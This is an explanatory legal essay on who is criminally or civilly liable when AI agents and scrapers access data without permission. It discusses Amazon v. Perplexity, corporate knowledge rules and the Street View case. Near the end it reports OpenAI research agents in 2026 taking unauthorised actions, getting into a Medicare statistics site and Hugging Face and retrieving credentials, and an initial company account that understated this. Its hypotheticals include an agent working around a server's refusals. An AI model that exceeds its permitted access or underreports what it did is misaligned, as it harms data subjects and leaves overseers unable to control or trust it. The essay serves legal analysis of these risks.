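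On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon. She indicated that it was a close call, but found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission and without Amazon's. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which the consent of Facebook's users did not protect a company that Facebook had told to stay away. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal.

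A three-judge panel set the injunction aside on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" covers people and companies, but the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. Access means entering a computer system, and only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions. The panel concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

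The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping to commit it, and the judges doubted that Congress intended that.

This concern for customers is reasonable, but the ruling still leaves them at risk. If the users are the ones who access Amazon, a court may next ask whether Amazon had authorised them to do so with an AI agent, a question the panel left open. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) observes that a person does the accessing, and that the hard part is identifying that person.

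The panel's treatment of California law is less convincing. Section 502 also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, which seems to describe a company whose servers direct an agent. Smith accepted that the state definition of access might be broader, but held that the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access. Smith did not explain why the user and the company could not both have caused it. Under Australian law, for example, it is enough that a person's conduct substantially contributed to the access. California courts need not follow a federal court's reading of a state statute, so they could decide differently.

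The two companies also disagreed about whose intent mattered. Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs, so any intent belongs to the user. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges did not answer that question in their ruling. They had decided that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so they did not need to decide what it intended.

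On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. It complained that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where new evidence about how Perplexity controls the Assistant could change the answer.

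### Agents that run on a company's own servers

The panel stressed that it was not setting general rules for AI agents. It expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. The law firm Cooley thinks that agents that do not route their requests through the customer's computer will carry more legal risk.

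The hospital-spending crawl is an easy case on this point. The company typed in the goal, and its own servers sent the requests to the hospital. There was no customer between them, so the company is the only person who could have accessed the letters. *Amazon v. Perplexity* therefore gives it no defence, and the remaining questions are whether the access was authorised and what the company intended.

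If the company had hired an agent that ran on an AI provider's servers, it would be harder to say who accessed the letters. The requests would then come from the provider, which might not know that its customer was interested in hospitals. If the answer depends on where the agent runs, the provider accessed the letters, though the customer would have done so if the same agent had run in the customer's browser. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their tools visit. That is sensible advice, but it is odd for criminal liability to pass from an agent company to its customers because the company changed where its software runs.

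In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Zefang (Jeff) Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for rather than where it was running, because agents are increasingly moving to providers' servers and a rule based on location will not last. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to have the same permission as the user. A website could rebut that presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own ends, such as gathering data for a separate product.

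This seems a better way to decide whose access it was, but it helps little when the data is an exposed record. The provider inherits whatever permission its customer had, but perhaps neither is allowed to read a hospital's letters. Wu would also attribute the intent to the user who gave the agent the task. That works well enough when a shopper asks for batteries and the agent buys them, but it works badly if the agent gets round a refusal the shopper never heard about, because giving an agent a task does not show that the user wanted every step it took.

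It is also unclear how much a provider can do before a court treats it as the one acting. The law professor Eric Goldman calls this an "undefined and currently invisible line" in his comments on Kieran McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). He compares the Perplexity case with Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped brokers get scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through its own IP addresses to make them harder to block. An AI provider that routed a customer's crawl through its own addresses for the same reason would look more like RMG than like Perplexity.

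### What a general instruction covers

Once a court has decided who accessed the letters, it must decide what that person intended. An operator gives an AI agent a goal rather than a list of web addresses, and the agent may pursue the goal in ways the operator never considered.

The criminal law has long dealt with people who use others to steal. If a man lifts a small child through a window to fetch a stranger's purse, he is the thief, although he never touched it. If he sends the child for his own coat and the child also brings back the purse, he has not stolen it, at least until he decides to keep it. The child takes the purse both times, so the man's guilt depends on what he wanted.

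British law applies the same idea. Anyone who starts an AI agent "causes a computer to perform any function" under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, even if they didn't choose any of the addresses it visits. The computer can be the operator's own laptop.

The operator would also struggle to argue that the agent alone caused the requests. In English law, another adult's free and informed choice can break the causal link between a defendant's act and its consequences. But an AI agent is not a person, so a court would probably treat its choices as the workings of a machine the operator had switched on.

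The prosecution will struggle to prove intent, because the access that the person *intended to secure* must have been unauthorised. An operator who says "find hospital spending figures" intends to reach published figures, which hospitals let anyone read. The operator did not intend to reach the letters, so the charge fails on intent and the court need not consider what the operator knew.

The instruction "Collect everything on this site" is wider. The intent under section 1 need not be directed at particular data, so a prosecutor could argue that wanting every file includes wanting the letters. The defence would say that "everything on this site" naturally means everything the site offers to visitors. Even if the prosecutor won that argument, an operator who believed the site held only public documents would lack the required knowledge.

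| Instruction to the agent | Access the operator intends | Main difficulty for a British prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| "Find hospital spending figures" | To published figures | The intended access was authorised |
| "Collect everything on this site" | To every file, arguably including the letters | The operator did not know that any file was off limits |
| "Collect everything, and keep trying if the site refuses" | To files the site refuses to send, if there are any | Proving that the operator knew a refusal would mean no permission, rather than too many requests |
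| "Find patients' letters" | To the letters | Little, unless the operator thought the hospital had published them |

A broad instruction could count more heavily against an operator in New Zealand, where recklessness about permission is enough. It shows that the operator chose not to exclude anything, which matters if they had also recognised that some files might be private. In the United States, it adds little to a charge under (a)(2), which requires intention.

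The same instruction can also mean different things depending on what the operator knows about the agent. Suppose that in earlier crawls the agent reacted to refusals by looking for unprotected copies of the same file. An operator who has seen this and repeats the instruction unchanged has a fair idea that the agent will do it again. If they realise that this is virtually certain, an English court may infer that they intended it.

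For the same reason, an instruction to open only public pages and stop when refused access is good evidence for the operator. It loses most of its value if tests had shown that the agent ignored it.

After AI agents broke into other companies' systems during security tests in July 2026, Techdirt reported a general view that CFAA charges were unlikely, partly because no human had decided to break in. Techdirt also said the agents had done what people asked, which was to achieve a goal by any means necessary. An operator who actually gives that instruction leaves the means to the software but does not necessarily ask it to break in, so the instruction alone is better evidence of recklessness than of intention. Robert Morris could not argue that he had left the means to the software, because he had built the break-in methods into his worm himself.

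A Singapore contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), gives some support for looking at what people knew when they set the software up. After a fault on an exchange, trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, with no human involved. The exchange argued that the trader had known the price was a mistake. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place, and rejected the argument. But they emphasised that the software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input. The person who starts an AI agent is less able to predict its choices, so a court may learn less about any particular request from that person's state of mind at launch.

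### When the agent writes "these look private"

In version B, the agent logs that the letters look private and carries on. A prosecutor might argue that the company had this information from that moment, because the log was on the company's own systems, in plain English, and any employee could have opened it. If a junior researcher had done the crawl by hand and written the same note, at least the researcher would have known that the letters looked private. It seems unfair for a company to escape the consequences of a warning by replacing the researcher with software.

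The legal rules that attribute a worker's knowledge to an employer require a worker who knows something, and here there is no such worker. Wu quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view the agent has no knowledge to pass on. Its note is accurate and available, but no one knows what it says until they read it.

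The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool supports the same conclusion. A company that calls its agent only a tool cannot easily blame it for opening the letters. The description also limits prosecutors, who, if they accept it, cannot treat the agent's note as anyone's knowledge until someone reads it.

The defence therefore seems to have the better argument where the offence requires knowledge and nobody read the log. The prosecution can still use an unread log if staff deliberately avoided reading it. An engineer who switches off an alert for private data because the alerts are "bad for us legally" looks wilfully blind.

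The company might point to the log's length to explain why nobody read every line, but that is a weaker explanation for why nobody looked for warnings. If the agent wrote one line for each of 50,000 pages and a person took ten seconds over each line, reading the log would take nearly three and a half weeks of full-time work, but searching it for words such as "private" or "patient" would take minutes.

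How the warning reached the staff may matter more than what it said. A line in a stored log proves very little about what any person knew. An email alert to a named engineer is stronger evidence, although people leave emails unopened. The strongest would be a screen that displayed the warning and made the engineer click "continue" before the agent opened another letter. The engineer could still claim to have clicked without reading, but a jury need not believe it. Many systems record who opened a file and when, so investigators may be able to show that an employee viewed the log after the agent opened the tenth letter and before it opened the eleventh.

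An agent's written reasoning also may not accurately record why it acted. A language model produces that text in much the same way as any other text, so the text can omit something that affected what the model did next, or give a reason that had no effect. An agent might write that some letters look private and then open more because of an unrelated setting. It might also open them without writing anything, which would not show that they looked public to it.

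This weakens any attempt to treat the log as the agent's own guilty mind and attribute that state of mind to the company. It matters much less if an employee read the line, because a warning can alert its reader to a risk whether or not it explains the model's behaviour.

The accuracy of the warnings does affect what a reader would have learned from them. If the agent had written "looks private" about 3,000 pages and nearly all were press releases, an employee could reasonably have stopped taking the phrase seriously. Ignoring it would be much harder to excuse if the agent had used it only for the 40 letters. A court would need the whole log to know which happened, and a prosecutor who shows the jury only one line gives them a misleading picture.

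In version C, the log might record a plan such as "the server refused, so I will try the archive". If nobody read that entry either, it does not show that anyone at the company knew of the refusal. It is useful mainly for working out what happened and showing what staff would have known if they had looked.

### Objective standards instead of intentions

According to Wu's summary of their article, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs lack intentions, so the law should hold the people and companies who use them to objective standards of conduct. A court would ask what a reasonable operator would have done, such as excluding patient portals or making the agent stop when a site refuses access. It would not have to look for a state of mind or decide whether a line in a log amounts to knowledge.

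Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright infringement, where civil courts already impose liability without proof that anyone meant harm. Applying their approach to unauthorised access would be a much bigger change, because an operator who had never noticed any risk could commit a crime by failing to act as a reasonable operator would. That is close to the test the House of Lords abandoned in *R v G*. The proposal is more attractive for damages or a regulator's fine, and EU data-protection law already accepts negligence.

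Wu starts from a similar premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Wu argues that if AI systems have no intentions, the intent the CFAA requires must be a human's, and that a presumption in favour of providers keeps the Act aimed at real intrusions. Websites could still close accounts, block traffic or sue for breach of contract. Those remedies suit Amazon, which has a contract with its customers, but they do little for a patient, who has no contract with the scraper's operator and may never learn that anyone copied the letter.

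The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned of "liability gaps" in a 2025 discussion paper on AI. These are cases in which an autonomous system causes harm but no person or company is legally responsible. The Commission discussed the option of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could have duties of their own, but did not propose any reform.

Giving AI agents legal personality would not obviously help with exposed records. A convicted program would have no liberty to lose, and no money unless the law required someone to provide it. Operators might even use the program to deflect blame from themselves. The lack of a guilty person is also not always a flaw in the law. If a company took sensible precautions and its agent still opened a letter that nobody noticed, there may have been no crime.

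### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California civil cases, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule is in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, quoted here from FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

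The definition of AI reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. An AI agent clearly fits this definition. A simple crawler that follows every link by a fixed rule may not, because it infers very little, but its operator could hardly claim that the crawler had acted autonomously.

The section removes one defence but does not prove any part of the plaintiff's case. If a claim requires the defendant to have known something, the plaintiff must still show that somebody knew it. The defendant may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people.

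The distinction may be difficult to apply, because the same facts can support a forbidden argument and a permitted one. The company in the hospital-spending crawl could not argue that it was not responsible because the agent opened the letters by itself, but it could apparently argue that it told the agent to find spending figures and had no reason to expect letters. Perplexity could probably still make its argument against Amazon, because it said that the user was responsible, not that the AI was.

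The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, describes section 1714.46 as a rule for civil actions. Section 502, the computer-crime law, allows both private lawsuits and prosecutions, so the arguments available in each could differ. A hospital suing the company over the letters could use section 1714.46 to stop it from blaming the agent's autonomy, but a prosecutor could not, and would have to prove the company's knowledge beyond reasonable doubt.

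## When does a company know or intend what its scraper does?

A company acts through its staff, so a prosecutor who charges a company must show whose state of mind counts as the company's. Countries differ mainly in how senior that person must be, and in whether the prosecutor needs to identify one at all.

The rules are easiest to compare on one set of facts. A junior engineer checks the hospital-spending crawl while it is running and finds that it has saved ten patients' letters. She is sure that the hospital never agreed to this. But she wants the job finished on time, so she lets it continue and tells nobody senior, and it opens thirty more. If opening those thirty was unauthorised and the engineer has committed an offence, has the company committed one too?

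### The United States: any employee

American federal law would probably treat an employee's knowledge or intent as the company's. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose staff had given a sugar company illegal rebates.

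The employee can be of any rank and may even have disobeyed orders. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction even though its purchasing agent had been told not to join the boycott. The engineer's silence therefore doesn't help her employer. Watching the crawler was her job, and she left it running to finish the company's work.

The company would have a defence if the employee had let the crawl continue so that she could secretly sell the letters. In 1962 an appeals court reversed convictions of Standard Oil's Texas subsidiary because the employees had acted for someone else's benefit.

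*Respondeat superior* attributes an employee's fault to the company but does not increase it. If the engineer only suspected that the letters were private, she lacked the intention that section (a)(2) of the CFAA requires, so there is no such intention to attribute to the company. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company should also consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers took part and how good the company's compliance programme was. A case based on one junior engineer's silence during one crawl would therefore be unattractive to them.

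### Can a company know something that no employee knows?

Suppose instead that the engineer sees the crawler saving files from a folder but never opens any of them. A colleague in another team knows that the folder holds patients' letters and that the hospital wants outsiders to stay away, but has never heard of the crawl. Neither knows that the crawler is opening letters without permission. An American prosecutor might try to add their knowledge together.

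The main authority for combining what different employees know is a banking case. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Bank of New England did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" within their jobs. Under that instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.

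The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. Judge Bownes, writing for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, rejected the argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). He reasoned that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, so they should not be able to plead that no single employee had all the relevant knowledge. The jury had convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

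The prosecution hardly needed the collective-knowledge theory. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff also had instructions, in an internal memo and the branch manual, to treat several transactions as one if they totalled more than $10,000.

The offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully, so knowledge alone was not enough for a conviction. The jury had to find that an employee wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank was "flagrantly indifferent" to its obligations. Bownes relied on Supreme Court decisions that had defined wilfulness under regulatory statutes as disregard for the law and indifference to its requirements.

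Critics of the theory object that a company can be found to have a guilty mind even when none of its employees had one. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ordered a new trial in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, after the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew.

The theory would probably fail against the company with two employees who each knew only part of the facts. Pooling what they knew might show that the company knew the hospital objected, but neither employee intended to open a letter without permission, and combining their knowledge does not create that intention. Flagrant indifference is also a poor substitute for intention, because (a)(2) requires intentional access rather than wilfulness. The bank's case also differed because the bank had a legal duty to file reports, so failing to file them was itself the offence.

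A less famous part of the decision may be more useful against scraping companies. The judges let the jury consider what the bank did after the last withdrawal in the charges. In August 1984 the branch manager and a head teller learned that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, while there was still time to report the latest one. The bank reported none of them until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. Similarly, if a company decided to keep patients' letters for months, a prosecutor could use that decision as evidence that opening them had not been an innocent mistake.

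### The United Kingdom: a senior manager

For most of the last century, a British company usually committed a crime requiring a guilty mind only if its "directing mind and will" had one. HSF Kramer, a law firm, says this typically meant directors at board level or others with ultimate control. In a 1971 case about the advertised price of washing powder, the House of Lords held that a Tesco branch manager did not count as the company for this purpose, and a junior engineer would be even further from the board.

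Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule by making a company guilty if a senior manager committed the offence. But it covered only listed economic crimes such as fraud, not computer misuse. According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 250 of that Act replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026 and applies the senior manager rule to every criminal offence.

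The rule therefore now applies to unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that it also covers data-protection offences, which would include recklessly obtaining or keeping personal data under section 170. The old rule still applies to a crawl that finished before 29 June.

A person can be a senior manager whatever their job title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the definition covers people who play a significant role in decisions about how to manage the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manage those activities. In a scraping firm with five staff, an engineer who runs all the crawls might qualify. The junior engineer in the example almost certainly does not, so her employer is not guilty.

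The answer changes if she tells the head of data collection, who understands the problem and orders her to continue. The prosecution need only show that this manager was acting within their actual or apparent authority, not that the company authorised or knew about the conduct. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that proving it had reasonable procedures gives the company no defence, although it does when the charge is failing to prevent fraud.

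This gives companies a poor incentive, because the engineer's employer is less likely to be liable if her warning never reaches anyone senior. A manager who tells staff not to send such warnings may be wilfully blind, but a manager who never thought to set up a reporting system is at most negligent.

Section 170 partly closes this gap because recklessness is enough for the offence. If the head of data collection was reckless in approving the crawl without a filter, and the crawl collects patients' letters, the company may be guilty too, even if no engineer reports a letter.

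New Zealand courts have a more flexible rule. In *Meridian*, a 1995 appeal from New Zealand, a fund manager's chief investment officer had bought a large stake in a company without telling his own board, and the fund manager should have disclosed the purchase. The Privy Council held that the officer's knowledge counted as the fund manager's, because otherwise the board could avoid the disclosure law by paying little attention to its traders. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about a company that pays little attention to its crawlers, but a junior engineer running a crawler has much less authority than a chief investment officer.

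### Australia: the board, a manager or the culture

Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code attributes an employee's conduct to the company if it was within the scope of the job. Intention, knowledge and recklessness have a separate test. The company has the required state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence, and a prosecutor can prove this by showing that:

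- the board took part in the offence with the required state of mind, or permitted it
- a "high managerial agent", meaning someone senior enough to represent company policy, did either of these things
- the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence
- the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it.

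Australia's main access offence covers only data behind an access control, so this example assumes that the letters had one. Since the engineer told nobody senior, the prosecutor would have to rely on the company's culture. A relevant factor under the Code is whether she reasonably expected that a high managerial agent would have allowed the offence. She might have expected this if managers had answered earlier warnings with "leave it unless somebody complains". Her silence would look much more like her own failure if they had trained her to pause a crawl whenever private data appeared.

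Under Part 2.5, a company's failure to maintain a law-abiding culture can establish the knowledge that an offence requires, even though such a failure sounds more like negligence. Read literally, the culture provisions could make a company guilty of knowing access when its worst fault was complacency. Prosecutors have rarely relied on them, so it is unclear whether a court would read them that way.

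Under the theory of "systems intentionality", developed by 	Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts, so she would not start with individual employees. For example, if a bank's software went on charging fees to dead customers for years despite complaints, it would be hard to call the charges accidental, even if every employee who saw one assumed that another department would fix it.

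The American judges in *Fidlar* also looked at how LPS used its harvester, but they treated this as evidence of what its staff intended. Bant would attribute the intention to the company directly. For the hospital-spending crawl, a court would examine which addresses the crawler could request, what it did with files that looked private, who received its alerts and who could stop it. If the company had programmed it to mark suspected letters "private" and save them anyway, keeping private letters was part of the system, and whether the engineer told anyone would matter much less.

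The theory is attractive because, under it, a company cannot avoid responsibility by spreading a decision among many people. But systems also do things nobody wanted. Forty letters in 50,000 pages may show only that a filter was bad, and treating every bad design as an intention would remove the difference between intention and negligence. The theory seems most convincing when a company keeps a system running after its effects have become obvious.

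### What Google's Street View cars collected

Google's Street View project raised many of the same problems on a much larger scale. Between 2007 and 2010, its camera cars carried antennas to map Wi-Fi networks, which help phones work out their location. Google needed only basic facts for this, such as each network's name and signal strength, but the cars also stored payload data, meaning whatever people were sending over unencrypted networks as a car passed. Judge Bybee (2013), in *Joffe v. Google, Inc*, wrote that Google collected about 600 gigabytes in more than 30 countries, and that payload data can include emails, passwords and documents.

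Google's collection of WiFi data came to light after inquiries by German data-protection authorities. Google's *WiFi data collection update* (May 2010) described it as "quite simply" a mistake. According to the update, an engineer wrote the code in 2006 for an experimental project, and another team started its own project a year later. Google said that it had typically collected only fragments and had never used them in a product. It later admitted that it had collected entire emails and passwords.

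The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, found that the engineer had collected the data on purpose. He was working on Street View as a side project and wanted to see whether the data could be useful elsewhere in Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, in October 2006 he gave the whole Street View team a document noting that Google would log payload data, and he also told two other engineers, one of them a senior manager.

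He had considered privacy, but reasoned that the cars would not stay near any one person for long and that Google would not show users the raw data. His document included a reminder to discuss privacy with a company lawyer, but according to International Business Times UK's *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data*, that discussion did not happen before the project began. At least once, he examined the data to find out which websites people visited most. He dropped the idea after a member of Google's search team told him it had no value.

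The Street View managers said they had not read the document and did not know about the payload data. One senior manager said he had approved the document before it was written. An engineer who checked the code line by line for bugs said he had not noticed what it collected. Engineers could change the software without a manager's approval. But the FCC accused Google of withholding an email in which the engineer who wrote the code openly discussed his review of payload data with a senior manager.

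Grimmelmann, who had earlier called Google "a company out of control" on privacy, mostly blamed the managers. In *Google's Wardriving* (The Laboratorium, 2012), he observed that the engineer had thought about the law more carefully than most programmers do, and even appeared to have read some legal scholarship. It was the managers' job to make sure the engineer talked to the lawyer.

### Why nobody prosecuted Google

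The Justice Department closed its investigation in May 2011. In a letter quoted by EPIC (2014), a privacy group that supported the people suing Google, the department acknowledged that Google's equipment had collected the contents of emails, but said it had "decided not to seek charges" under the Wiretap Act. According to Google, the department had access to its employees and reviewed the key documents before deciding. The department did not publish detailed reasons.

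Attributing the engineer's intention to Google was probably not the main obstacle. According to the FCC findings quoted in ITPro's *Google engineer created snooping algorithm*, he meant to keep the payload data and examine it in case other Google projects could use it. If so, he was acting in the course of his job and for Google's benefit, so under *respondeat superior* his intention counts as Google's, regardless of what his managers had read.

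The law on open Wi-Fi was a more serious obstacle. The Wiretap Act punishes people who intentionally intercept electronic communications, but exempts communications "readily accessible to the general public". That includes radio communications that are not scrambled or encrypted. Google argued that the exemption covered unencrypted Wi-Fi. A federal judge first rejected that argument at the end of June 2011, weeks after the Justice Department had closed its case. Prosecutors may have been reluctant to bring criminal charges on an untested reading of the Act.

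In April 2012, the FCC gave a similar reason for taking no action over the interception. It said there was no clear precedent for applying section 705(a) of the Communications Act to Wi-Fi. It also had "significant factual questions" that it could not answer because the engineer had invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. But it fined Google $25,000 for obstructing its investigation. EPIC called the investigation inadequate because the FCC had relied on Google's statements instead of examining the American payload data.

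People whose data Google had collected brought the civil case, *Joffe*. In September 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that Wi-Fi data is not a "radio communication" under the Act. It also held that the data is not readily accessible in the ordinary sense, because Wi-Fi signals do not travel far and most people lack the expertise to intercept and decode them. EPIC's *Ben Joffe v. Google* records that in December the judges withdrew only the second holding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Google's appeal in June 2014.

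*Joffe* allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether Google had intended the interception. It also gives little help to a patient whose letter is on an open web server. Even the reasoning the judges withdrew depended on Wi-Fi data being hard to capture, whereas anyone with a browser can open an exposed record.

Google settled with 38 American states and the District of Columbia for $7 million in March 2013. It settled the class action for $13 million and agreed to destroy the data. JURIST's *US federal appeals court rejects appeal over Google Street View class settlement* (2021) reports that the class included around 60 million people. That was too many to pay individually, so the money left after legal fees and awards to the named plaintiffs went to internet privacy groups. France's data-protection regulator had separately fined Google €100,000, its highest fine at the time.

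Google faced a problem similar to the one in version D of the hospital-spending crawl. It had promised to delete the British payload data, but admitted in July 2012 that it still had some. By then nobody at the company could claim not to know what the cars had collected.

On similar facts today, a British prosecutor would need to prove that a senior manager had committed the offence, and a manager's approval of a document without reading it would not prove that. The senior manager who discussed the data with the engineer would be a more promising target. In Australia, a prosecutor could point to the unread document, the advance approval and the freedom to change code without permission as evidence of a culture that tolerated lawbreaking. Bant's theory would also make it hard for Google to call the collection a mistake, because its cars ran the same software for years.

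### When only the AI agent noticed

In the Street View case, investigators could examine the engineer's intentions. That is harder in version B of the hospital-spending crawl, where the agent logs that the letters look private but no employee reads the log.

*Respondeat superior* does not help the prosecutor here, because no employee is at fault. Nor does collective knowledge, which combines only what employees know. The prosecution in *Bank of New England* relied on documents, but people had written them for other people to read.

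A British prosecutor would also fail unless a senior manager had been reckless at launch or had deliberately avoided reading the log. An Australian prosecutor would have a better chance under Part 2.5, because its culture provisions do not expressly require any individual to have known about the offence. The prosecutor could argue that a company tolerates unauthorised access if it routinely leaves its agents' warnings unread. But a court may hesitate to find that a company knowingly did something that nobody there knew about.

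On Bant's theory, much might depend on whether the company designed the agent to label private files. If it did, it had a system for recognising them and chose what should happen next. If the agent added the warning unprompted, the company had not planned for it, and the lack of anyone to read it looks more like carelessness.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's behaviour be used as evidence about the people responsible for it. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They do not want to make AI a legal person.

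The safety features seem the most useful of these, because people choose them. The lack of an instruction to stop at private data is some evidence of what precautions the operator took. The agent's own predictions are weaker evidence. Even if the agent recognises a patient's letter, that does not show that anyone at the company foresaw it would find one, which is what a prosecutor must prove.

Mukherjee and Chang also warn that blame may fall on the nearest person, regardless of how much control they had. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but later charged the backup driver. In a crawl, the nearest person might be an engineer who was on duty but had never been told to read the log.

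### Is it better to be a company or a person?

When someone runs a crawler alone, the same person sees the information and makes the decisions. The table covers cases where the offence requires knowledge and the access was unauthorised. In the Australian entry, the letters were also behind an access control.

| Defendant | Only the person watching the crawler knew | A senior manager also knew and ordered it to continue | Only the agent's log noted the problem |
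|---|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | Likely guilty | Does not arise | Not guilty, unless they chose not to look |
| American company | Likely guilty | Likely guilty | Not guilty, unless staff chose not to look |
| British company | Not guilty, unless that person was a senior manager | Likely guilty | Not guilty, unless a senior manager chose not to look |
| Australian company | Guilty only if its culture was at fault | Likely guilty, unless it proves due diligence and its culture was sound | Uncertain; depends on its culture |

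An American company is in a worse position than a person because it is liable for what all its employees do, even those who disobey it. It also has no constitutional right against self-incrimination. The Street View engineer could decline to answer the FCC's questions, but the FCC could fine Google for failing to respond properly. Companies also tend to leave more evidence, such as design documents and internal emails. In the EU, a data-protection regulator can fine a company for negligence without identifying the employee at fault.

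In Britain and Australia, a company is often harder to convict than a person, because a junior employee's knowledge usually does not make the company guilty. No court can imprison a company, and a large company can more easily afford lawyers and settlements. Google paid more than $20 million over Street View but was never convicted, while Laurelli was convicted over documents he found through a Google search. The two cases involved different laws, so the comparison is rough.

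The engineer can still be liable when the company is. A British court could convict her and acquit her employer. The opposite happened in *Bank of New England*, where the jury convicted the employer and acquitted the two head tellers.

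## What do the OpenAI incidents of 2026 show?

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government statistics website. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The Australian incident is the closest real counterpart to the hospital-spending crawl, because the agent was looking for published figures on health spending.

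### An agent looking for the cost of skin medicines

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, manages health data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). The OpenAI agent reached a much less sensitive system, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is run by the government agency Services Australia. The public can use it to generate reports on the use of medical services and on drug spending.

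OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model by giving it research questions that it was supposed to answer from published sources. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to OpenAI, the model had difficulty finding the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

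Most of the dates come from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

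After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began reviewing billions of training and testing runs and found the incident. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Albanese announced the incident on 23 September.

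In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. But in its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials, though it still maintained that the model had not accessed individual patients' records.

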